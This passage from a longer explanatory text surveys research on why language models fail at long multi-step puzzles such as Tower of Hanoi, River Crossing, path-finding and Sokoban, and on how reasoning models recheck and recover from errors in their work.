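The Tower of Hanoi shows how quickly this can fall. The puzzle has three pegs, with disks stacked on the first peg in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the $n - 1$ smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves.

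Ten disks take 1,023 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right completes them all without an error with probability $0.999^{1023}$, or about 36%. At 99.99% per move, the probability is about 90%. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution for other sizes:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
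| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time solves most five-disk puzzles but almost no nine-disk ones. Plotted against the number of disks, its success rate appears to collapse suddenly, even though its accuracy per move is the same from the first move to the last.

The estimate $p^n$ assumes that steps are independent, which they rarely are. It may be too low if a model can notice a mistake and go back, and it is too high if one error makes the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. Deleting the earlier steps from the prompt reduced the effect in models that weren't writing a reasoning trace. Asking models to check their answers did not fully remove it. Writing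 out intermediate steps greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in one reply.

### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple paper, used four puzzles whose size they could change without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Typical point of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of $n$ disks | $2^n - 1$ moves | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
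| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row with one gap | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Take $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river in a small boat | Grows roughly in proportion to $n$ | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Combine two stacks of $n$ blocks in total into one, alternating between them | Grows roughly in proportion to $n$ | 30 blocks |

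In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for puzzles with up to three actor-agent pairs, and three people for larger ones.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning trace on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has no comparable reasoning training. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move and accepted any valid solution, even a long one.

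Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, models that don't write out their reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, though the reasoning models' accuracy collapsed at a larger puzzle size.

The reasoning models' traces grew with puzzle size until accuracy was close to zero and then got shorter, although most were well below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a limit on how well reasoning models can use extra computation, but a model that stops early because the answer looks too long to write would produce the same pattern.

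The simulator also checked the many complete solutions Claude attempted in its traces. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a right answer early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the right answers mostly came late, after several wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, no attempt was correct, and Claude often stuck to an early wrong answer.

Simple accumulation of errors is enough to explain R1's fall to zero at nine disks. R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight disks, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move over 255 moves. At the same accuracy, it would solve about 3% of attempts with nine disks, which take 511 moves, and all 25 attempts would fail about 43% of the time.

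Other results don't fit a constant error rate. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If every move were equally likely to go wrong, the first error would come at about the same point in both. The differences between puzzles are even larger. Models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that take around 100 moves, yet failed on River Crossing puzzles that take 11, with a first error as early as move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few training examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs.

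### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the tests had measured the wrong thing. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of this short comment, and Lawsen ran the experiments.

One objection concerns the length of the answer. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, so the solution for 12 disks fits within 64,000 tokens and the one for 13 doesn't. The models already failed at eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that they failed before reaching the limit but argues that models choose to cut long answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

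In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and replied that the first wrong move comes far too early for abbreviation to explain it. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. A model that abbreviates its answer should leave a correct but unfinished list, so the reply is convincing for these errors, although it doesn't rule out that the model cut some attempts short.

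*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the objection with Gemini 2.5 Pro by asking for only a few moves at a time and starting each new prompt from the position the model had reached. Each answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks, in ten trials per size. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. They often moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule or getting closer to the goal.

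Long answers therefore can't be the whole problem. But splitting up the answer doesn't stop errors from accumulating, because the model still has to get all 255 moves right. Splitting it up may also make the task harder, since the model has to work out from each new position which part of the solution it has reached.

Another objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable, was correct. With a boat that holds $k$ people, the puzzle has a solution only if $k$ is at least four or there are at most $2k - 1$ pairs. The limit for a three-person boat is therefore five pairs, but Apple's original tests included puzzles with more and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these puzzles, but they point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

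When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzles are long but simple. One pair can row another pair across, come back together and fetch the next, so nobody is separated from their agent. For 100 pairs this takes 197 trips, 99 over and 98 back. With five pairs and a boat for three, this routine is impossible and few sequences work. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of difficulty when the steps repeat.

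Lawsen also noticed that the original Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum number of moves, while the simulator accepted any valid solution. Models may have wasted effort finding the shortest plan, which is a much harder problem. The later version of the Apple paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

### Knowing a method and carrying it out

Lawsen asked several models to write a program that prints the 15-disk solution, rather than to list all 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for this puzzle are so common that a model can recall one without reasoning, and that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves. Both points can be true, since the models knew a correct method, at least as a familiar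 program, but couldn't follow it reliably for hundreds of moves.

Apple's own experiment supports this. When Shojaee and colleagues added the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi to the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks, which suggests that the difficulty was not in finding the method.

The paper also reports no improvement when the prompt for Checker Jumping includes an algorithm, but here that doesn't show that the model failed to follow a known solution. The algorithm tries every possible move and backtracks when it gets stuck, so the model still has to do the whole search.

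Lawsen's comment also applies the $p^n$ argument to tokens. If each of 10,000 tokens is right with probability 99.99%, the whole answer is right less than 37% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues responded by testing R1 at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always pick the most probable token instead of choosing partly at random. R1 failed at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, where it had solved 18.2% with random sampling, and at Blocks World with only four blocks, where it had solved 44.1%.

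The test shows that unlucky random picks are not the main cause. It doesn't rule out accumulating errors, because the most probable token can also be wrong, and each extra move is another chance for that to happen. At temperature zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time it sees the same problem. The Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position per size, so 25 attempts at a given size provide little more information than one.

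*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers more direct evidence that errors accumulate. The models had to write the first moves of a ten-disk solution. The disks were labelled in random order instead of by size, so a memorised list of moves was useless. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves required grew, much as in Apple's tests, and the curve fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors add up. The same happened on an arithmetic problem when the prompt gave the full procedure. A good fit can't prove that the models reasoned correctly, but it shows that accuracy can collapse without a sudden failure of reasoning.

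### The Deterministic Horizon

If errors accumulate, there should be a number of steps beyond which a model fails more often than it succeeds. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured this number for twelve models in *The Deterministic Horizon*. In their main test, the model has to turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping adjacent items. A puzzle's depth, the smallest number of swaps that solves it, ranged from 1 to 60. Any sequence of swaps that ended in the right order counted as correct.

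For every model, accuracy fell to 50% somewhere between depth 19 and depth 31. The researchers call this depth the deterministic horizon. The table shows it for five of the models, together with their scores on puzzles deeper than 20:

| Model | Horizon | Working alone | With a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19 | 17% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 28% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 35% | 94% |
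| Llama-3.3-70B | 28 | 25% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29 | 40% | 93% |

o3-mini has the highest value, 31. Reasoning training seems to extend the horizon only slightly on this task, although the reasoning models ran at medium effort and might have done better at a higher setting.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. Guo, Wu and Yiu describe the chance of an error at step $d$ as

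$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma \frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the error rate at the start and the second term is the increase with each step. For GPT-4o, $\epsilon_0$ is 0.02 and the increase is 0.001 per step, so the risk grows from about 2% at the beginning to 4.2% at step 22. The chance of getting $m$ steps right is then at most about

$$\exp\left(-0.02m - 0.001\,\frac{m(m+1)}{2}\right),$$

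which is 77% for 10 steps, 50% for 22 and 34% for 30. With a constant error rate of 2%, it would take about 34 steps to reach 50%. The researchers chose these numbers to fit GPT-4o's scores, so the close match isn't independent confirmation.

The researchers suggest that errors become more frequent because the model spreads its attention over a growing amount of earlier text and so has trouble picking out the current state. In five open models, attention did spread out as traces grew longer, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors.

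Encouraging the models to reason longer raised their scores by about 1 point. Telling them the number of swaps in the shortest solution raised scores by 4 to 7 points. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions of optimal length added 0.9 points. Guo, Wu and Yiu conclude that the models' design limits their performance, but a single training experiment on a small model is weak evidence for this.

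The much higher scores with a solver are less surprising than they look, because the solver finds the full solution and the model only has to give it the puzzle and copy the answer. One of the three researchers works for two companies that may have a commercial interest in AI systems that use tools, though neither funded the study.

GPT-5 wrote valid plans of many hundreds of steps when it had the rules in PDDL, so the horizon isn't a general limit on plan length. Many plans in that setting repeat the same pattern. The newest model in the horizon study, Claude Opus 4.5, is about a year old, so the range of 19 to 31 may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

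### Following links through a long list

The solution to the Tower of Hanoi is famous, and it gets longer very quickly as disks are added. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted a test whose solutions grow more slowly and that models could not have memorised. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* presents their dataset, DeepRD, which contains 2,220 problems about finding a path through a network.

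In DeepRD, the model receives a list of one-way links between numbered points and has to find a path from one point to another. Suppose the links are (2, 3), (4, 1), (3, 6), (5, 4) and (5, 3), and the model has to get from 5 to 6. Point 5 links to both 4 and 3, and the model can't tell which to take until it looks a step further and sees that 3 leads to 6 and 4 doesn't. This problem has two branches and a lookahead of two, meaning that it takes two rounds of search to determine the first move. DeepRD goes up to 16 branches and a lookahead of 800.

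The hard part of NLGraph, an earlier collection of similar problems, has an average lookahead below two. On it, the reasoning models o3-mini and R1 scored 99% and 96%, compared with 75% for GPT-4o and 79% for V3. On DeepRD, R1 and o3-mini did well up to a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, and then their accuracy dropped to zero. The drop came at shorter lookaheads when there were more branches. The researchers could afford to test the full o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it solved 10% of the problems with two branches and none of the others.

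The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits, and they wrote less on the largest problems, as in Apple's tests. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 traces in which R1 wrongly concluded that there was no path. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a link in the middle of the search, and in 5 it had missed one of the links leaving the starting point. After missing a link, it usually continued correctly along the wrong branch. Of another 20 traces that ended in a wrong path, 16 contained a link that R1 had invented. R1 generally searched sensibly, but one mistake about a link was enough to make its answer wrong.

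In a simpler version of the test, each point has only one link leading out of it, so the model can follow the chain without searching. Accuracy was much higher but still dropped on long chains. When the list gave the links in the order of the path, every model was nearly perfect. The hard part was finding the next link in a long, shuffled list. A problem with 8 branches and a lookahead of 100 has at least about 800 links, so DeepRD's larger problems test reading as well as reasoning.

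The researchers also turned the networks into logic problems. Each link became a sentence such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and the model had to name only the next step of a proof. Scores began to collapse at much shorter lookaheads, around 16 to 32, and settled near chance, which is 50% with two branches and 25% with four.

Rameshkumar and colleagues measured real networks and proofs to judge how much this matters in practice. In two large collections of networks, a lookahead of 100 was at the 99th percentile, so most questions about them would be easy enough for R1. In a collection of mathematical proofs, the median length was 16 lines and a quarter had more than 32. The researchers compare these lengths with the collapse on logic problems, but a line of a written proof isn't the same as a round of search through invented words, so the comparison gives little reason to expect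 failure on half of real proofs.

### Sliding tiles and pushing boxes

In the 8-puzzle, the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. No position needs more than 31 moves, but the puzzle has no simple routine like the one for the Tower of Hanoi. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave 50 of these puzzles to four models without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% when the prompt demonstrated a simple search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one puzzle with any prompt, mainly because it made impossible moves.

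GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68% when it had up to three more attempts. Each attempt started from its last valid position, and the model was told what had gone wrong and how long the shortest solution was. The puzzles it solved took an average of 24 minutes and 49 moves, compared with 21 moves for the shortest solutions. Success didn't fall steadily as solutions got longer, so accumulating errors can't be the only problem.

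To remove errors in tracking the board, Schepanowski and Ling then asked for one move at a time and gave the model the current board, a list of valid moves and its previous move. No model solved any puzzle within 50 moves. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every run, which ended the attempt. GPT-5-mini made about 47 valid moves on average but got only about six steps closer to the goal.

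The researchers conclude that the models can't plan well even when the board is tracked for them. But the set-up also removed the model's earlier reasoning between turns. If GPT-5-Thinking worked out a plan on one turn, it no longer had that plan on the next, and a new plan might begin by undoing the last move. GPT-6 Astra similarly scored lower on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness discarded its reasoning. The board-tracking result is therefore weak evidence about how well models plan when they keep their earlier reasoning.

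Sokoban offers newer results. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026), published in October, includes tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on puzzles with two, three and four boxes. The models saw a picture of the board and had to write the whole plan without seeing the result of any move. In the "deadlock" puzzles, some permitted pushes make the puzzle unsolvable, but the harm becomes apparent only later. The "fork" puzzles offer several permitted choices, some of which lead to dead ends. Each score comes from 100 puzzles:

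| Puzzles | Model | 2 boxes | 3 boxes | 4 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 42% | 19% |
| Deadlock | GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 23% | 17% |
| Fork | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 34% | 7% |
| Fork | GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 20% | 12% |

Gemini's scores fall faster than they would if each box added the same risk of failure. Its score of 74% with two boxes corresponds to a success rate of 86% per box, which would give 55% with four boxes, but it scored 19%. A likely reason is that each new box gets in the way of the others and makes them harder to place.

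Losing track of the board explains only part of this. On another set of four-box puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 21% without seeing the results of its moves and 32% with a new picture after every move. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 13% without the pictures and 3% with them. Up-to-date pictures should have prevented most tracking errors, so the models were probably also choosing bad pushes, though they may have misread some pictures. The tests didn't include GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on other long puzzles.

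For a smaller model, keeping track of the board made a much larger difference. The researchers trained a model with 14 billion weights on two-box puzzles to draw the board it expected after each move. Given a real picture of the board every five moves, it solved 40% of four-box puzzles, compared with 2% for a version trained to write only the moves. When the researchers replaced its drawings with blank grey images, its score fell to 1%. Replacing them with accurate pictures raised its score only from 40% to 43%, so inaccurate drawings did not cause most of its remaining failures.

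## How reasoning models check their own work

Reasoning models often check their work partway through a trace, with phrases such as "wait, let me check". On mathematics problems, roughly 85% to 95% of these checks only confirm what the model has already written. The few that find an error still matter, because accuracy drops by one to four points when researchers remove all the checks. Reasoning models also recover well from errors that researchers plant in their traces, far better than earlier models did, but there is much less evidence that they catch their own mistakes.

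### Self-correction before reasoning models

Before reasoning training, asking a model to check its answer usually made the answer worse. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had four models answer a question, review the answer for problems and then answer again. The table shows their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words:

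| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 questions and the other models answered a sample of 200, so GPT-4's drop of 6.5 points corresponds to 13 questions. GPT-4 started with 191 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so a review could improve its score only slightly. Even if it had corrected all nine, changing 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones would have lowered its score. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in these questions look plausible and that asking for a review pushes the model to choose a different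 option.

Earlier papers reported gains from self-correction because their experiments stopped the loop as soon as the model's answer matched the known solution. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. But the rule prevents the model from changing a correct answer, and it can be used only when the solution is already known.

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four puzzles. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. The other two were Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, a sound verifier did the judging while GPT-4 received the same prompt up to 15 times. The researchers also measured separately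 how often GPT-4 accepted correct and wrong solutions:

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 as checker | Sound verifier as checker | Correct solutions GPT-4 accepted | Wrong solutions GPT-4 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 3% | 0.5% |

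GPT-4's own checking helped only in Blocksworld. In graph colouring, it classified 72% of the proposed solutions correctly, but it did this by rejecting nearly all of them when most were wrong. The sound verifier helped in every puzzle, even though it gave GPT-4 no information about its mistakes. Adding feedback on the first error raised the Blocksworld score further, to 87%, but made little difference in the other puzzles.

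### When checking helps

Suppose a model's attempts at a problem are correct with probability $p$. A checker accepts correct attempts at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, and the model keeps trying until the checker accepts an attempt. On any one try, the chance of a correct and accepted answer is $pa$, and the chance of a wrong and accepted one is $(1-p)b$. The accuracy of the accepted answers is therefore

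$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Suppose a model is right half the time and retries until a checker accepts its answer. If the checker accepts a fraction $a = 0.8$ of correct answers and $b = 0.4$ of wrong ones, accuracy rises to $0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2)$, or 67%. If $b$ is also 0.8, accuracy stays at 50% despite the extra attempts. Checking raises accuracy when $a$ is larger than $b$ and lowers it when $b$ is larger. A sound verifier accepts no wrong answers, so $b = 0$ and accuracy is 100%.

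A quite poor checker can thus still be useful. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* for a simplified model that checks each reasoning step and redoes those it rejects. Given unlimited tries, checking improves accuracy whenever the checker's two error rates, $1 - a$ and $b$, add up to less than 1, that is, when $a > b$.

Small gains in accuracy per step add up over a long solution. A model that gets 99% of its steps right completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. The weak checker from the example above, with $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, raises the accuracy per step to about 99.5% and the chance of a perfect solution to about 60%. The model has to write about 126 steps instead of 100, because the checker rejects a fifth of the correct steps.

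A checker that rejects too many attempts can make the method useless. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted correct solutions about six times as often as wrong ones, so the formula predicts an improvement. But if 4% of attempts were correct, GPT-4 would accept only about 0.6% of all attempts, and more than 90% of the time it would accept none of 15 tries.

The formula assumes that $p$ is the same for every problem, but further tries can't help with problems the model never solves. This may be part of why GPT-4 reached only 55% in Blocksworld, where the formula gives 75%. The formula also treats $b$ as a fixed property of the checker. But when a model checks its own work, the misunderstanding that produced a wrong answer can also make the answer look right, so $b$ may be highest for the errors the model tends to make.

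Yu and colleagues tested their theory on tiny networks with 1 to 16 million weights, trained to multiply numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. Checking generally improved accuracy when the network rarely rejected correct steps. In Sudoku, it also helped to let the network go back several steps, probably because a wrong board often breaks a visible rule. Going back did not help in multiplication, where a wrong intermediate number looks no different from a correct one.

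Reinforcement learning then unexpectedly made the multiplication networks more lenient checkers, but no better at telling correct steps from wrong ones. They rejected fewer correct steps and accepted more wrong ones. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of steps available during training, since each unnecessary rejection uses one up. Language models may behave differently, because these networks used no natural language.

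### Most rechecks change nothing

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines what rechecks do in real reasoning models. It uses 3,427 traces from each of eight models, which range from 7 billion parameters to the 685 billion of an updated DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from five mathematics sets, including AIME and MATH500. A language model marked every line that stated a possible final answer, and a program compared each marked answer with the known solution. Everything between one stated answer and the next counted as a recheck. People reviewed 426 of the marked answers and agreed with 94% of them.

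More than 90% of the rechecks were confirmatory, meaning the new answer matched the previous one or both were correct. Most models corrected a wrong answer in less than 2% of their rechecks. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of all tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The low share of corrections doesn't by itself show that the models check badly, since most rechecks have nothing to correct if most first answers are right. The share of wrong answers that rechecks fix is a better measure. If a model's first answers are 80% correct, a gain of 3 points means that it fixes a net 15% of its wrong answers, which is a real benefit but leaves most of the errors in place.

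Kang and colleagues counted only what a model does after its first full answer, but a model can also catch a slip halfway through a calculation. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied these intermediate checks in four models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They used GPT-5 to find the lines in each trace where the model commented on its own reasoning, which often made up a third of the trace or more, and to separate "rethinks", in which the model changes its approach, from "rechecks", in which it verifies a result it already has. In Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of these lines, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

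The exact share depends on the problems and on how the rechecks are labelled. For another part of the project, Long and colleagues collected about 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, and GPT-5 labelled roughly three in ten as having found or corrected an error.

Both teams found that models recheck more on easy problems than on hard ones. On MATH500, the easier set, models reach their first answer early in the trace and then spend a long stretch confirming it. On AIME problems, they spend more of the trace reaching a first answer. Frequent use of "wait" is therefore weak evidence that a model found a problem difficult or discovered a mistake. But a lack of rechecks can also be a bad sign. When misleading names made R1 fail at a simple grid task, it almost stopped writing "wait" and similar words.

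### Cutting the rechecks

If most rechecks change nothing, skipping them could save tokens. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to recognise when a trace states an answer, and ended the reasoning at the first one. In a version that allowed some rechecks, another small model predicted from the question whether they were likely to help. If so, the reasoning continued until the third answer.

Long and colleagues left the rest of the trace alone and interrupted only the rechecks. Whenever the model began one, their program inserted a sentence telling it that the result needed no further checking. In the selective version, the program first looked up the 30 most similar rechecks in its collection and intervened only if more than 80% of those had been unnecessary. The table shows the average change over five mathematics sets:

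| Method | Model | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first answer | Qwen3-8B | −29.9% | −3.8 points |
| Stop at the first or third answer | Qwen3-8B | −24.5% | −2.9 points |
| Suppress every recheck | Qwen3-8B | −11.4% | −1.4 points |
| Suppress every recheck | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −11.0% | −2.5 points |
| Suppress every recheck | QwQ-32B | −12.7% | −1.7 points |
| Suppress selected rechecks | Qwen3-8B | −8.6% | +0.5 points |
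| Suppress selected rechecks | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −7.8% | −0.9 points |
| Suppress selected rechecks | QwQ-32B | −8.9% | +0.6 points |

Suppressing every recheck always lowered accuracy, so the rare corrections do help. Suppressing rechecks selectively kept accuracy about the same, and the small gains could be due to chance. The selective method also saved less than the abstract of *Self-Verification Dilemma* suggests. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained, but that figure comes from suppressing every recheck on MATH500, which lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 0.6 points. The selective method's reduction there was 16.8%.

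A simpler method suppresses checks that the model begins with low confidence. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, noticed that models tend to begin a confirmatory check with less confidence than other kinds of reflection. When the researchers restarted a trace several times from the same point, the model sometimes checked and sometimes carried on. They therefore set the probability of "wait" to zero wherever it was already low. This shortened the output of five models by 8.4% to 18.7%, with accuracy nearly unchanged.

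The models in these cutting experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and the problems are all mathematical. A few extra corrections could easily justify a third more tokens in a task where a wrong answer leads to a harmful action, whereas on a mathematics test it only loses one point.

### Why training on rechecks still helps

If rechecks rarely fix anything, it seems odd that models learn more from traces with many rechecks. To investigate, Kang and colleagues took correct traces with at least six rechecks and cut them at different points, from the first answer to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each version of the data. Every version contained 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest traces covered 3,405 questions, while the one with the shortest covered 6,754.

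The models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher on average, despite training on half as many questions. Nearly all of the gain, 3.75 points, came from more accurate first answers. Later answers added only 0.3 points, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of rechecking per problem. Kang and colleagues suggest that rechecks often solve the problem again in a different way, so a model can learn several methods for one question from a trace with many rechecks.

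Varying the share of training traces that contained a real correction, from none to all, did not consistently change the models' accuracy or their ability to correct themselves. Whatever the mixture, the answer following a wrong one was correct only about 4% to 6% of the time. Imitating corrections evidently did not teach these small models to recognise when an answer needed correcting.

Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. In one model with 7 billion weights, it raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points and the contribution of rechecks by 0.1 points. In a model with 32 billion weights, it raised first-answer accuracy by 4.6 points and the contribution of rechecks by 0.3. R1-Zero's traces contained more rechecks as training progressed, but these may therefore have accompanied better first attempts without causing much of the improvement.

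Yu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that learning to judge steps may improve the internal representations a network also uses to produce them. Some of their tiny networks became better at multiplication after learning to label steps as right or wrong, even when they didn't check their steps during the test.

### Recovering from planted errors

Natural mistakes are hard to study because researchers can't control when they occur, so several teams have inserted errors themselves. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer. A model will usually correct a user who claims that 1 + 1 is 3, but when the same claim begins its own answer, a model without reasoning training often stops there without correcting it.

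Tsui calls this difference a blind spot and measures it as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy drops when an error is in its own text rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models had the knowledge to correct many of the errors but didn't use it when the error appeared in their own text. Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots.

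When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, the average blind spot shrank by 89%. With its reasoning trace turned off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases, or 79.3% when "Wait" was added. With its normal trace, it reached 89.4%. The blind spot probably comes from the training data. The typical example in ordinary fine-tuning sets contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while the typical example in two large sets of reasoning traces contains 30 in one set and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 5,300 reasoning traces reduced its blind spot by 76%.

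However, every answer that models check in Tsui's test is wrong, so the test measures how often a model misses an error but not how often it would abandon a correct answer. A prompt that made models doubt everything would also score well, even though doubting correct answers lowered the scores of GPT-4 and Llama 2 in 2023.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested harmless changes as well as harmful ones. They interrupted traces from nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. At each point, they made one of seven changes. Some left the reasoning correct, such as a paraphrase or a valid step by another model. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated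 trace. The model then continued eight times, and the researchers counted a recovery if more than half of these attempts were correct.

The models nearly always recovered from text inserted into their reasoning. In one example, a model was solving a problem about a two-digit number with a 5 placed in front of it. After an inserted passage about the American government's power to end slavery, it wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that the problem was about a two-digit number, and returned to it. After an inserted false rule about multiplying by 9, it compared the rule with the problem and rejected it. Early interruptions did more damage than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps interspersed with their own reasoning.

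Recovery depends mostly on which model continues the trace. When QwQ-32B continued interrupted traces from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it recovered in 97% of cases. When the smaller model continued traces from QwQ-32B, it recovered in 67% of cases, hardly more than with its own traces.

Adding "Wait" after the change helped much less here than in Tsui's test, presumably because these models already produce such words on their own. On logic problems, it improved recovery from a wrong step by less than one point. It helped most when the change was an unrelated trace inserted near the beginning, where the gain was about 20 points. It made almost no difference after a valid step by another model, so it didn't noticeably push these models away from correct reasoning.

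In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) put the flawed working into the prompt, which let them include some larger commercial models. They gave 13 models partial solutions, each with one wrong calculation, to 100 GSM8K problems and had the models complete them. Compared with correct partial solutions, accuracy fell by 58 points for the smallest model, Ministral 3B, 56 for Gemma 3 4B and 7 for GPT-5.2. It did not fall for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. When a partial solution gave 42 + 14 as 54, GPT-4o mini used 54 in its answer. Gemini 3 Flash, given a different problem with a similar slip, called it a typo and recalculated.

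### A change of style

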